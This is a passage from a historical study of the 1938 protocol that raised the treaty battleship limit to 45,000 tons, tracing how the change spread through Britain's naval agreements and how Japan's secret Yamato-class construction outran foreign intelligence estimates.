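The British and French made their case at the Foreign Office on 12 April, in the first meeting under the consultation paragraph of Article 25. Kennedy reported the meeting to Washington the same day. The French naval expert, De Leuze, regretted that any departure was necessary and wanted it kept as narrow as possible. He said that if the parties fixed no new limit, other naval powers on the continent would feel encouraged to build, and the construction might spread from battleships to smaller ships. France wanted the parties to agree on a figure and publish it quickly.

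Chatfield was under pressure because Britain's naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged it to tell both countries what it was going to build, and the House of Commons was pressing for an early statement of the new programme. He could not give the two countries or the Commons a definite answer until he knew the maximum size of a battleship. He also regarded the principle of limiting individual ships as "of the utmost importance", because the British and the Americans had argued for it together throughout the earlier negotiations.

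The British then weakened their own bargaining position by saying repeatedly that any reasonable limit, "even a high one", was better than none. They asked whether the Americans, if they could not state precisely how far they would go, could give an approximate figure that they knew they would not exceed. Chatfield made clear that the British would disclose their own figures as soon as the Americans showed they were ready to discuss a limit.

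This was a sound argument for having a limit. A navy that knows its rivals will stay below 45,000 tons can design a ship to fight them, but without that knowledge it has to guess and will probably guess high. A published ceiling would also have given Germany and the Soviet Union a figure to keep to. But the Americans now knew that Britain would accept a limit well above the one it wanted, and their attaché had already told them which one that was.

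### 45,000 tons or nothing

Washington took three weeks to answer. Meanwhile, the US Senate was considering a large naval construction bill, and on 2 May it adopted an amendment that tentatively limited American battleships to 35,000 tons. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Limit to Battleships* (1938) reports that the limit would apply unless the President determined, through consultations with other naval powers, that others were exceeding it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said this would stop the United States from leading a world armaments race. The amendment was in effect a domestic escalator clause, with much the same trigger as Article 25. It left the judgement to Roosevelt, whose government had said in March that it lacked convincing evidence but had since given notice anyway.

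On 3 May Hull told Kennedy that the United States could accept a new ceiling after all. It would agree to 45,000 tons, "the lowest figure we could accept", and keep the existing 16-inch limit on guns. He did not say why he had dropped the demand for freedom over gun size, which he had pressed firmly in March. This was a real concession, because the navy was interested in 18-inch designs. It also brought the American position into line with the British notice, which had never mentioned guns.

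The British tried again for a smaller ship, and Kennedy passed on their reasons on 7 May. In a telegram that Roosevelt approved, Hull answered that the 45,000-ton figure had come from a "careful study of our needs" and that the United States had agreed to a limit at all largely because of British arguments. He wrote that the British should now choose between signing an agreement on 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns and joining the Americans in recognising that the parties had failed to agree, which would leave each with "complete freedom".

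The threat was credible because the American navy preferred having no agreement. Under Article 25, unless the parties agreed otherwise by the end of June, each would be free to build ships as large as it thought necessary. The United States had wanted that in March, while Britain and France feared it. An agreement needed the consent of all three, so the limit could not be lower than the highest minimum that any of them would accept. Britain would have signed for 42,000 tons and France would have welcomed a lower limit, but neither preference mattered once the United States had said that it would rather have no limit than one of 44,000.

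Britain's only other leverage would have been doubt about whether 45,000 tons really was the American minimum. The US Navy's first sketches for a fast battleship had been about 4,000 tons heavier, so the Americans had considered larger ships. But 45,000 tons was still 2,000 more than the reported size of the Japanese ships that were supposed to justify the change. On the information available, 43,000 tons would have been enough to match Japan, and Goodall thought Britain could accept that figure. Hull spoke of American needs and did not claim that matching Japan required 45,000 tons. Article 25 allowed each party to depart from the treaty limits as far as it considered necessary for its own security.

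Article 25 instructed the parties to keep departures from the treaty's limits to a minimum, which gave the British an argument for a smaller increase but no way to enforce it. If the treaty had instead kept the 35,000-ton limit in force until the parties agreed on another, the Americans would have had to bargain for any increase, and the British could have held out for 42,000 tons. But that rule would have given Britain and France a veto over American ship design. The Americans would probably not have signed such a treaty in 1936, since Roosevelt had wanted an escape clause even before the London conference met.

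The British still gained something from the consultation. In March the United States had ruled out any limit on size or guns for the rest of the treaty's term, but within two months it had accepted limits on both. The consultation served its purpose of producing a limit where there would otherwise have been none, although the party that wanted the largest ships chose the number.

### The protocol of 30 June

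By 2 June the British had accepted the American terms. Kennedy reported that Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, gave the French and American representatives a draft protocol that afternoon. Hull had suggested exchanging identical notes, but the three parties agreed to sign a single document. Britain planned similar, separate protocols with Germany and the Soviet Union.

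The three governments signed on 30 June, a day after the ninety days ran out, and the protocol came into force at once, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). A party therefore had almost no time in which it could lawfully have begun a battleship of unlimited size. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India had taken no direct part in the talks and did not sign, but Britain told the French and American embassies in official notes that all four agreed.

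The protocol raised the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000, an increase of 28.6 per cent. The maximum gun calibre stayed at 16 inches, where it had been since Japan refused to accept a lower limit in 1937. The new tonnage limit applied to all the parties, whether or not they had asked for it. It also raised the threshold for using Article 25, which applied when a foreign ship exceeded the treaty's limits. A Japanese battleship of 43,000 tons, the kind of ship that had prompted the change, would now have been within those limits. To go above 45,000 tons under Article 25, a party would have needed reports of a ship larger than that.

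Duff Cooper told the Commons on the day of the signing that the limit was "higher than His Majesty's Government had desired" but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard (1938)). Britain did not intend for the time being to build battleships above 40,000 tons. On 4 July Reginald Fletcher, a Labour member and former naval officer, asked whether the government would now approach Japan and try to avoid the "shocking waste of money" on larger ships. Butler said that Britain was always ready to talk if Japan showed any desire to, but he feared that asking again would achieve nothing. He hoped the Japanese government would notice the question and his reply.

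## How the change reached the other European navies, and how the limits ended

### Britain's separate agreements

The protocol of 30 June 1938 bound only the parties to the 1936 treaty, but by the end of the year the 45,000-ton limit also applied to Germany, the Soviet Union, Poland and Italy. Britain had spent three years getting other European navies to accept rules like those of the treaty, mostly through separate agreements, so a change made in response to Japan also changed the limits for navies in the Baltic and the Mediterranean.

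The first agreement was with Germany. In notes exchanged on 18 June 1935, Britain and Germany limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, and both called the arrangement permanent. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) records that Germany accepted the ratio "in all circumstances", whatever other powers built. If "abnormal and exceptional construction" elsewhere violently upset the balance between navies, Germany could ask Britain to examine the situation, but the ratio stood unless both agreed to change it. Article XXI of the Washington treaty likewise gave a right to request a review but not to build more.

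Submarines were an exception. Germany had the right to as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, provided that its fleet stayed within the overall 35 per cent. It undertook to stop at 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage unless a situation arose that "in their opinion" made more necessary. Before going further, it had to give notice and hold a "friendly discussion" with Britain, but Britain could not veto the increase. The 1930 escalator clause also relied on a party's own opinion, but it required new construction by an outside power. The German right did not depend on any other country's actions, so it was not strictly an escalator clause, although newspapers later called it one.

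On 17 July 1937 Britain signed agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union that bound both to most of the 1936 treaty's limits on individual ships and to its exchange of information. Germany would sign only if the Soviet Union accepted similar terms, according to a press report from that month at Papers Past. Both agreements came into force on 4 November 1937 and were to run until the end of 1942. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1937), a survey of new treaties in a German law journal, found that most of their articles followed the 1936 treaty word for word and that the safeguards were identical. The main difference for battleships was a gun limit of 16 inches from the start, because Japan had already refused to accept 14.

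Britain was also negotiating with the Nordic countries, Turkey and Poland, all of which had accepted the rules in principle by late 1937. It signed with Poland on 27 April 1938.

### Why the new limit could not stay outside Europe

The safeguards became easier to trigger when Britain copied them into two-party agreements, because more countries were outsiders. The Polish agreement, published in the official gazette Dziennik Ustaw as *Układ między Rzecząpospolitą Polską a Wielką Brytanią w sprawie ograniczenia zbrojeń morskich* (1938), allowed a departure when any "Government not a party to the present Agreement" authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. The United States and France were parties to the 1936 treaty, but not to this agreement or to the German and Soviet ones.

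An American battleship of 45,000 tons would therefore have been lawful under the 1936 treaty as amended, but it would still have triggered the safeguards in Britain's other agreements. If Britain had left the German limit at 35,000 tons, Germany could have cited the American ship, given notice and, ninety days later, been free of any agreed limit. A new limit of 45,000 tons was safer for Britain than no limit.

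Britain itself also needed the other agreements changed, because it had separately promised Germany and the Soviet Union that it would not exceed 35,000 tons. American and French consent did not release it from those promises.

### The Soviet exception in the Far East

The Soviet agreement included a provision meant to keep an increase in one ocean from spreading to another. The Soviet government would not accept limits on its Pacific fleet while Japan had none, and its demand for an exemption was one of the greatest difficulties in the negotiations, according to a New York Times dispatch reprinted in Papers Past's *Naval Agreements*. The signed agreement exempted Soviet naval forces in the Far East from the limits on ships until the Soviet Union and Japan reached their own agreement.

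A condition made the exemption work as a regional escalator clause. The Soviet Union promised not to build or acquire oversized ships for the Far East unless Japan or another power there did so first. If one did, the Soviet Union had only to notify Britain before laying down its own, without waiting ninety days or consulting anyone. It could not use the ships anywhere else, or transfer them later to the Baltic or the Black Sea. Britain could share the notice only in confidence, and only with other powers with which it had similar agreements.

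The Soviet Union also did not have to report ships that it both built and used in the Far East. A member of the Commons asked about a ship whose parts came overland from Europe to be assembled on the Pacific coast. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* records that the government's spokesman called this "a new situation" and said that what the Soviet Union built in the Far East was its own concern. A large part of a Pacific ship could have come from European factories without Britain knowing.

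The geographical restriction sensibly addressed the problem of 1936, when Britain's worry about submarines in Europe had led to increases in the Pacific, but it bound only the Soviet Union. An oversized Soviet battleship at Vladivostok would still have counted as an outsider's ship under the 1936 treaty and Britain's agreement with Germany, neither of which contained an exception for the Pacific. Germany, which had no Pacific coast, could have cited that ship as grounds for building a larger battleship. The British government told the Commons that Germany had accepted the wording of the Soviet exemption, but nobody seems to have claimed that Germany had given up its safeguard.

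The regional clause made little difference in 1938, because the new limit applied everywhere. The agreement had allowed 45,000-ton Soviet battleships only in the Far East, and only in reply to another power's ship. Under the new limit, they became lawful in the Baltic as well.

### The protocols with Germany, the Soviet Union and Poland

Germany signed its protocol with Britain on 30 June 1938, the same day as the three treaty powers. The Soviet reply had not yet arrived, as Duff Cooper told the Commons that day (Hansard), but the Soviet Union signed on 6 July. The higher limit reached each country as follows:

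| Country | Agreement that set the limit | 45,000 tons agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | With Britain, 17 July 1937 | 30 June 1938 | 30 June 1938 |
| Soviet Union | With Britain, 17 July 1937 | 6 July 1938 | 6 July 1938 |
| Poland | With Britain, 27 April 1938 | 22 July 1938 | 22 November 1938 |
| Italy | The 1936 treaty and its protocol | On accession | 2 December 1938 |

In the oddest case, Britain and Poland agreed on a limit of 35,000 tons in April, four weeks after Britain had given notice that it would depart from that figure. A protocol signed with the agreement therefore provided for consultation if circumstances changed before the agreement took effect. On 2 June British officials told the Americans and the French that they would withhold ratification until Poland accepted the higher limit too (Kennedy). The resulting text, *Protokół między Rzecząpospolitą Polską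 a Wielką Brytanią podpisany w Londynie* (Dziennik Ustaw, 1938), gave the changes in Britain's other naval agreements as the reason for the increase and mentioned no foreign ship. Poland had no battleships, so the change mattered only because it kept Britain's obligations consistent.

The Polish gazette dates the exchange of ratifications of the protocol to 22 November, and The National Archives (1938) gives the same date for the British ratification. UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Polish Agreement of 27 April 1938* (1938) says the protocol entered into force on 12 September, which cannot be right because the Polish president did not ratify it until 6 October. The 35,000-ton limit in the Polish agreement, like the 14-inch gun limit of 1936, therefore never bound anyone.

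Italy had been waiting for a political settlement with Britain before joining the 1936 treaty. The two countries signed an agreement in Rome on 16 April 1938 that covered Italy's accession, among other matters (US State Department, *Naval clauses*), but Italy did not accede until 2 December. It accepted the protocol the same day (UK Parliament), so it too joined under the 45,000-ton limit.

The limit on total tonnage restricted how many bigger ships Germany could build. When a member asked whether the protocol affected the 35 per cent agreement, Duff Cooper replied that the proportions would "remain exactly the same". If the British total for battleships had been the 525,000 tons of the Washington treaty, Germany's share would have been 183,750 tons, enough for five ships of 35,000 tons or four of 45,000. The Soviet Union and Poland had not accepted a limit on total tonnage.

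The German total still depended on how much Britain built. If Britain built two battleships of 40,000 tons each instead of 35,000, the Commonwealth's fleet would be 10,000 tons larger, and Germany's allowance would therefore be 3,500 tons larger.

### The French and British pledges

France had tried to contain the increase before the consultations began. In his reply to the American notice of 31 March, Paul-Boncour declared that France would keep its own ships within the existing limits "as long as no continental European power" departed from them (Paul-Boncour). This was in effect an escalator clause that France applied to itself, and it could be triggered only by the rivals France most feared, not by what Japan, the United States or Britain built.

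When the new limit came into force, Britain told all the naval powers with which it had agreements that it did not intend "for the present" to build a battleship above 40,000 tons, and that it trusted the other European powers would not do so either. The two battleships in its 1938 programme would stay within that figure and carry 16-inch guns. The statement was not legally binding, and each of the other governments had just obtained, or was about to obtain, the right to build up to 45,000 tons.

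If Britain had written a limit of 40,000 tons into its protocol with Germany, an American ship of 45,000 tons would still have triggered Germany's safeguard. The lower European limit would then have lasted only as long as Germany chose to accept it. A binding limit for Europe alone would have required new safeguards that ships built elsewhere could not trigger.

Germany did not stay below 40,000 tons. Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, gives the battleship Bismarck as 41,700 tons and its sister Tirpitz as 42,900. Germany had both under construction before either pledge, so the French condition had already failed when France announced it, and Germany had already decided against the restraint the British hoped for. Both ships exceeded the old limit but fell within the new one, so the protocol of 30 June permitted a size of ship that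 Germany was already building.

None of these agreements provided for inspection, so France could keep its pledge in good faith and not be able to tell whether its condition held. The British pledge is harder to judge because the war began fourteen months later, before Britain could have finished either ship of the 1938 programme.

### Germany's use of its reserved rights

In December 1938 Germany used two rights it had reserved in its agreements with Britain. It announced that it would build up to equality in submarines and arm two cruisers, then known as K and L, with 8-inch guns instead of the smaller guns planned. Geoffrey Shakespeare, the Admiralty's spokesman in the Commons, gave the fullest public account the following February (Hansard 1939). He dated the German notice to 13 December, though Hoerber gives the date of the German communication as 10 December.

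Germany's right to build more heavy cruisers was close to a true escalator clause. The 35 per cent ratio entitled Germany to five, but in 1935 it had privately agreed to build only three, provided no other power laid down more. The Soviet Union then announced seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, which counted as heavy under the treaty definitions. The Timaru Herald's *Naval Treaties* (1937) reported that Britain had accepted these guns because of Japanese cruiser development. Germany replied in July 1937 that its promise had lapsed, but it would not build the fourth and fifth ships unless special circumstances compelled it to.

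Japanese cruisers had thus helped to justify Soviet ones, which in turn released Germany from a promise to Britain. Each government had followed the procedure it had agreed to. Several members of the Commons suggested that the larger guns on cruiser K, launched in January 1939 as the Seydlitz, broke the agreement, but Shakespeare could answer that Germany had given the required notice before starting the conversion.

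The submarine claim caused more alarm. Going from 45 to 100 per cent of Commonwealth tonnage would more than double Germany's allowance, for example from 23,715 to 52,700 tons if measured against Britain's limit under the 1930 treaty. The Waikato Times' *Naval Strength* (1938) estimated that Germany already had 41 submarines against Britain's 43, but 24 of the German boats were small, so the gap in tonnage was much wider than the gap in numbers.

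The two naval staffs held the required discussion in Berlin on 30 December. Germany kept to both decisions and conceded only that the increase in submarines would be gradual. The consultations over battleships that spring had achieved more, since the Americans had at least accepted a ceiling. The submarine right already had a ceiling of 100 per cent, and Britain had nothing to offer in return for a lower one.

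Germany gave several reasons. According to Papers Past's *Reasons for German Naval Activity*, Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, blamed Britain's unwillingness to slow its rearmament and American hostility and arms plans. Hoerber's notes on the German communication refer to a perceived Soviet threat. Shakespeare told the Commons that Germany had "no nation in mind" and had referred only to the general state of international affairs. The inconsistency had no legal effect because the 1935 notes required only a German opinion, not evidence.

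A. V. Alexander, a former First Lord of the Admiralty, asked whether the extra submarines could be aimed at anyone but Britain and France. Shakespeare answered that exercising a treaty right was not "a threat to us or to anybody else". The agreement did allow the submarines, but his assurance that they posed no threat was unconvincing. Britain had responded to foreign submarines in 1936 by keeping old destroyers, and another member asked whether it would now build more new ones. Shakespeare would not say before the Admiralty presented its annual estimates.

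According to press comment in Papers Past's *German Claims*, critics had attacked the submarine right in 1935, while others had seen it as a concession made for an otherwise good agreement. The main limit remained in place. Germany's whole fleet still could not exceed 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's, so any extra submarines would leave it less tonnage for other ships.

### The denunciation of April 1939

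That limit lasted four more months. In a memorandum of 27 April 1939, the German Government (1939) declared that Britain's policy of "encirclement" had removed the basis of the 1935 agreement. Germany was objecting to the guarantees Britain had just given to countries Germany might attack. It treated the 35 per cent ratio as ended, along with a 1937 declaration that filled in the ratio's details and the exchange of information under the 1937 agreement, but promised to keep the limits on the size and guns of individual ships.

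Germany did not use an escalator clause to end its limits. In its reply of 23 June, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939), the British Government argued that neither agreement allowed one side to end it alone. The 1935 notes provided for a review of the ratio only if exceptional building upset the naval balance, and Germany neither claimed that this had happened nor asked for a review. The British Government said the 1937 agreement's "escalator clauses" were "not here relevant" because they covered particular departures and gave no right to cancel a whole part of the agreement.

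The ratio had been the most rigid of the limits, since no amount of foreign building entitled Germany to exceed it. But an escalator clause, which responded to shipbuilding, would not have met Germany's complaint about British alliances. The ratio also had not yet restricted Germany much in battleships. By Hoerber's figures, the battleships Germany had completed by April 1939 came to about 126,000 tons, or 24 per cent of the British total of 525,000. Bismarck and Tirpitz would have raised that share to 40 per cent, unless the British total grew as well.

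The limit that the escalator clause had loosened remained. Germany still professed to accept 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, but it no longer had to report what it was building. Britain replied that limits on ship size could not create a feeling of security by themselves, because the exchange of information existed to dispel false suspicions about how much each navy was building. It also asked whether Germany accepted the ban on new heavy cruisers, since the 35 per cent quota had kept Germany to five. Britain withdrew the forecasts of its own strength, which it had supplied only so that Germany could calculate its share.

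### Suspension in September 1939

War removed the limits on the parties to the 1936 treaty. On 10 September 1939, a week after entering the war, France notified the American ambassador, William Bullitt, that it was suspending the whole treaty under Article 24, and it sent similar notices to Britain, Canada and Italy. On 22 September Bullitt (1939), in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, reported that he was informing France that the United States also intended to suspend the treaty. The United States was at peace, and said it was suspending because several other parties had already suspended their obligations.

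Article 25 would have required France to identify an oversized ship, name a new limit and wait ninety days, but suspending the treaty required none of these steps. The escalator clause had left the parties with a higher limit and a duty to report their ships, and suspension removed both. Unlike the German denunciation, the suspension was lawful and in principle temporary, but the treaty expired at the end of 1942, while the war was still going on.

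## What was built, and whether the clauses restrained it

### The ships Japan was building

By the time France suspended the 1936 treaty in September 1939, Japan had spent 22 months building the battleship that the parties suspected but could never confirm. Its designers had started work in 1934, the year Japan decided to leave the Washington treaty, and drew up 24 studies over the next two years. The navy accepted a design in July 1936, according to *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japanese air and naval power. After some changes, the navy ordered the ship in March 1937.

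The Kure naval yard laid the keel of Yamato on 4 November 1937. The Mitsubishi yard at Nagasaki laid the keel of Yamato's sister ship, Musashi, on 29 March 1938, two days before Britain and the United States gave notice that they would exceed 35,000 tons.

Pyke puts the displacement of the Yamato-class battleships at 64,000 tons. Other figures range from 62,315 tons, in Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024), to Hall's 66,000. At 64,000 tons, Yamato was 83 per cent over the old limit of 35,000 tons and 42 per cent over the new limit of 45,000. It carried nine 18.1-inch guns, the largest any warship has mounted, when the treaty maximum was 16 inches.

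Japan broke no treaty by building these ships. They were still only designs when the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, and Japan had not signed the treaty that followed.

Japan wanted such large ships because it could not win a race in numbers. The United States had about 32 per cent of the world's industrial production and Japan had 3.5 per cent. According to Grew, the Japanese navy minister told party politicians in December 1936 that the new programme did not aim at equality in numbers. A navy minister had already told the Diet, the Japanese parliament, in secret testimony that freedom from the treaties would bring an advantage that "obviates the necessity for numerical equality". Captain Fred Rogers, the American naval attaché in Tokyo, reported this testimony in 1936, according to a chronology at NavWeaps.

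### How Japan hid them

Foreign navies followed Japanese shipbuilding largely through the published naval budget. To disguise the cost of the two battleships, the Japanese navy budgeted for three destroyers and a submarine that it never meant to build. It also officially called the 18.1-inch gun a 40-centimetre (15.7-inch) gun.

At Kure the navy put up fences and posted guards, and it covered the windows on the harbour side of passing trains. The Nagasaki yard was harder to screen, so the builders hung large curtains, and they put up a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. The workmen swore an oath of secrecy, and if one fell ill, the yard kept his job open instead of bringing in a replacement.

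The navy was more careful about what it said. Pyke describes a spokesman who denied that Japan was building any ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", which was literally true, while an admiral beside him failed to suppress a smile. In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin, the New York Times naval correspondent, asked the Navy Ministry for a statement that Japan was building nothing of 45,000 tons or more. He wanted to use it in his campaign against such ships for the American navy. Some officers were willing to give him a written denial, but the navy minister overruled them, and the ministry neither confirmed nor denied the reports.

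A false denial might have strengthened the American opponents of large battleships, but Japan did not issue one, just as it had not in the spring of 1938. It is not clear why. The minister may not have wanted to put in writing a lie that the launch of the ships could expose, or he may have refused on principle to discuss Japan's plans at all.

### What foreign navies believed

Foreign estimates of the ships were closest to the truth before Japan laid the first keel, and most of the later ones were worse:

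| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Guns | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Rogers, American attaché in Tokyo | Designs of 45,000 to 55,000 | Not given | NavWeaps |
| December 1936 | Naval attachés in Tokyo | Up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger | Grew |
| November 1937 | An Italian newspaper | Three ships of 46,000 | 16-inch | National Library of New Zealand |
| January 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | Probably twelve 16-inch | NavWeaps |
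| January 1938 | Soviet attaché | Barely above 35,000 | 16-inch at most | NavWeaps |
| October 1939 | American attaché | 40,000 to 43,000 | Twelve 16-inch | Pyke |
| November 1941 | American attaché | 40,000 | Nine 16-inch | Warshipsresearch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch | NavWeaps |
| December 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch | Pyke |

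The January 1938 estimates come from a survey that Rogers's successor, Captain Harold Bemis, made a little over two weeks before the three governments questioned Japan. Bemis thought the ships did not greatly exceed 35,000 tons. But persistent reports from abroad, especially from Italy, led him to ask his foreign colleagues, and he passed on their view that the ships were considerably larger. Few of these colleagues expected guns above 16 inches. The Soviet attaché believed Japan could not machine such a gun without importing equipment, and the Italian attaché thought a trial gun had burst.

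Nearly all the attachés correctly believed that Japan's ships exceeded 35,000 tons, which was all Article 25 required. An error of 19,000 tons did not affect whether the article applied, but it mattered a great deal when the parties had to decide how far to raise the limit. The American demand for 45,000 tons also looks less excessive in light of the survey than it did beside the 43,000 tons in the press, since three of the attachés expected 45,000.

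The British learned little more before the war. In January 1939 their assistant naval attaché returned from Nagasaki, where he had used the flashes of welding seen through the screens to estimate that the hull was more than 720 feet long. It was actually 839 feet. He also learned that the yard had enlarged and strengthened its building slip, and concluded that the ship was unusually large and heavy. On 1 March two members of the Commons asked whether the Admiralty had any information about Japanese battleships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons, and its spokesman answered that it had none (Hansard).

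Pyke blames most of these errors on Japanese secrecy, which he says left American officers to rely on their own assumptions. One was that a rival would do what their own side would do, an error known as "mirror imaging". The American navy was moving towards twelve 16-inch guns, so its attaché expected Japan to choose the same. The historian Thomas Mahnken, whom Pyke follows here, also warns against attributing all such failures to racism.

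The habit continued despite good evidence. In February 1944 American aircraft photographed one of the ships at Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific. Ship designers who studied the picture concluded that the ship displaced at least 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical. That August the Office of Naval Intelligence still listed Yamato at 40,000 tons.

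### What the other navies designed

The next table compares the Yamato class with the ships other navies designed in the same years. Displacements are in tons, and those for completed ships are standard displacements.

| Class | Limit its builder had accepted | Designed | Completed | Main guns | First keel | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000, then 45,000 from June 1938 | 35,000 officially | 41,700 and 42,900 | Eight 15-inch | 1936 | 1940 and 1941 |
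| Yamato (Japan) | None | 64,000 | About 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch | November 1937 | December 1941 and August 1942 |
| Lion (Britain) | 45,000, and a pledge of 40,000 | 40,550 | None | Nine 16-inch | 1939 | Never |
| H class (Germany) | 45,000 | 56,000 | None | Eight 16-inch | 1939 | Never |
| Iowa (United States) | 45,000 | 45,155 | 48,110 | Nine 16-inch | 1940 | From 1943 |
| Alsace (France) | 45,000, and a conditional pledge of 35,000 | 40,000 to 45,000 | None | Nine or twelve 15-inch, or nine 16-inch | Planned for 1941 | Never |
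| Montana (United States) | None after the treaty's suspension | 60,500 | None | Twelve 16-inch | Never | Never |

The 45,000-ton limit had its clearest effect on the Iowa class. In January 1938, before the parties began to discuss a new limit, American designers drew fast battleships of 50,940 to 59,060 tons. By June they were working to 45,000 tons. The General Board, which advised the navy on ship design, found it hard to believe that a ship 10,000 tons heavier than the South Dakota class would be only six knots faster. It also asked for a more powerful 16-inch gun, which raised the design to 46,551 tons. The designers brought it down to 44,560 tons by choosing a smaller turret, thinning some of the armour and using armour-grade steel in parts of the structure.

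They then found out, in November 1938, that the bureau responsible for guns had been designing a turret too large for the hull. Changing the hull would have added a lot of weight, so the gun designers produced a lighter gun that fitted the smaller turret. The final contract design came to 45,155 tons, 155 over the limit. With no limit, the navy could have built a heavier ship. But the Board's request for bigger guns suggests that it also treated the limit as tonnage available to use.

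The finished Iowa exceeded 45,000 tons by about 7 per cent, but this did not breach the treaty, which the parties had suspended before the United States laid the keel in 1940. With the limit gone, the navy also returned to a slower alternative it had studied in 1938 and enlarged it into the 60,500-ton Montana class. The design was within 6 per cent of Yamato's size, although the Americans still knew nothing of Yamato's real dimensions. They cancelled the Montanas in July 1943.

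Britain got a better ship design from the higher limit but was hardly restrained by it. When the Admiralty tried to fit 16-inch guns into 35,000 tons in 1937, it had to accept slightly less armour and leave out four of the ship's smaller guns and all its aircraft. The 1938 protocol allowed it to restore the guns and aircraft and add more armour and power. The government asked Parliament for the money on 31 May 1938, before the ninety-day wait was over, according to Papers Past's *Bigger Ships*. In December the Admiralty approved the design at 40,550 tons, slightly more than Britain had said it would build.

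Cost and the size of the home docks had determined that figure. During the war the Admiralty revised the design without regard to the docks or a treaty, and still reached only 42,550 tons. Designs studied in 1945 reached almost 60,000 tons, but Britain could not afford to build them. It had laid down two Lions in 1939, suspended work on them soon after the war began, and in 1942 scrapped what had been built.

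France kept to 35,000 tons until mid-1939, when French intelligence learned that Germany had started two H-class battleships. It believed they would displace 40,000 tons, though the design was for 56,000. Admiral François Darlan, head of the French navy, ordered designs for a ship larger than 35,000 tons. Late that year, when France had already suspended the treaty and no limit applied, his staff drew up versions of 40,000, 42,500 and 45,000 tons. The lowest figure matched what the French believed about the German ships, and the highest matched the protocol's limit. That limit still seems to have guided what the French considered reasonable, though their docks could barely take a 35,000-ton ship and would have discouraged anything larger anyway. Historians disagree about which version France would have built. The German victory in June 1940 ended the project before work on either ship began.

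Germany's H-class battleships are the clearest case of a government exceeding a limit it still claimed to accept. In April 1939 Germany promised to keep to the limits on individual ships. Within months it had begun two H-class ships that were 24 per cent over the tonnage limit, though it finished neither.

### Whether Japanese secrecy defeated the limits

Hall's judgement that one navy building in secret could make the whole treaty worthless is the strongest version of the case against the safeguards, but the dates support only part of it. The 14-inch gun limit lapsed because Japan openly refused it. The 35,000-ton limit is a better example of Hall's point, although a real ship, not secrecy, justified raising it.

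Japan had ordered Yamato four months before the treaty came into force, so Britain and the United States had grounds to use Article 25 from the treaty's first day. They gave notice eight months later. Japan's secrecy explains part of that delay and most of the argument over evidence.

Japan's secrecy probably also kept the new limit lower. If the Americans had known in May 1938 that Japan was building 64,000-ton ships with 18.1-inch guns, it is hard to imagine them settling for 45,000 tons and 16 inches, since they already had sketches of much larger ships. The limit on other navies' ships suited Japan, whose plan depended on having ships that no other navy could match.

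The American historian Malcolm Muir takes this as a failure of American rearmament. In an article that Pyke discusses, he argues that because the navy did not know what Japan was building, it measured its new battleships against "irrelevant benchmarks", such as the expiring treaties and British ships it would never fight. Pyke thinks the point valid but qualifies it. The treaty still bound American designers in the late 1930s, he writes, and they were mainly after enough speed to escort aircraft carriers and deal with Japan's fast Kongō-class battleships, which they did know about. He also regards the error as harmless in the end, because Yamato and Musashi spent the decisive years of the war idle and aircraft sank them both. (Pyke's account of the treaty itself needs care, since he has the parties raise the gun and tonnage limits together.)

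Pyke is persuasive about what happened, but nobody in 1938 could have counted on that outcome. A party that accepts a ceiling because it underestimates a rival takes a risk, even if the rival then wastes its advantage.

Better disclosure rules might not have helped either, because Japan had misled the other parties even while a treaty bound it. Under the 1930 treaty, it announced the Mogami class as light cruisers of 8,500 tons with 6.1-inch guns. The naval staff had secretly told its designers to allow for a quick change to 8-inch guns once Japan was free of the treaties. Mogami displaced 11,169 tons, though this is the "normal" displacement, which includes some fuel and is therefore higher than the treaty's measure. Japan later fitted the 8-inch guns. In April 1940 the American attaché correctly reported the change, but the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed his report because it thought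 the hull could not bear the weight.

### Whether the notices pushed Japan to build bigger

The day after Britain and the United States gave notice, Japanese naval circles told the Domei news agency that Japan would be "compelled" to build bigger ships if other navies actually started ships of more than 35,000 tons, according to a report in Papers Past. Foreign construction cannot have compelled Japan to build Yamato and Musashi, because Japan had accepted their design twenty months before the notices and had already laid both keels. Britain did not begin the Lions, the first foreign battleships under the higher limit, until more than a year after the statement.

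Japan did not enlarge the next battleships it started either. It laid down two more Yamato-class hulls, in May and November 1940. The first, Shinano, had slightly thinner armour than the original pair, and Japan later converted it into an aircraft carrier.

The American and British decision is more plausibly linked to the class planned to follow Yamato. In 1938 and 1939 Japanese designers began work on a battleship of about 70,000 tons with six 20-inch guns, though Japan never started building one. The timing fits a response to the decision, but the Japanese navy had wanted individually superior ships since 1934 and would probably have looked for a successor to Yamato anyway.

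Cruisers provide better evidence that rumour could drive building on both sides. The large Japanese cruisers that had worried American experts in February 1938 did not exist. Reports of them continued, and by 1941 they described ships of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. One report included a sketch from an informant at the Yokosuka dockyard. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers of the Alaska class to counter them. Japanese intelligence learned of the Alaskas, and the naval staff ordered large cruisers in reply but never laid one down. Most of this happened after the treaty's limits had ended, so no escalator clause caused it. But the parties had accepted unconfirmed reports as grounds for raising the battleship limit, and the cruisers show how badly such reports could mislead them.

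### Whether the ceiling held the other navies

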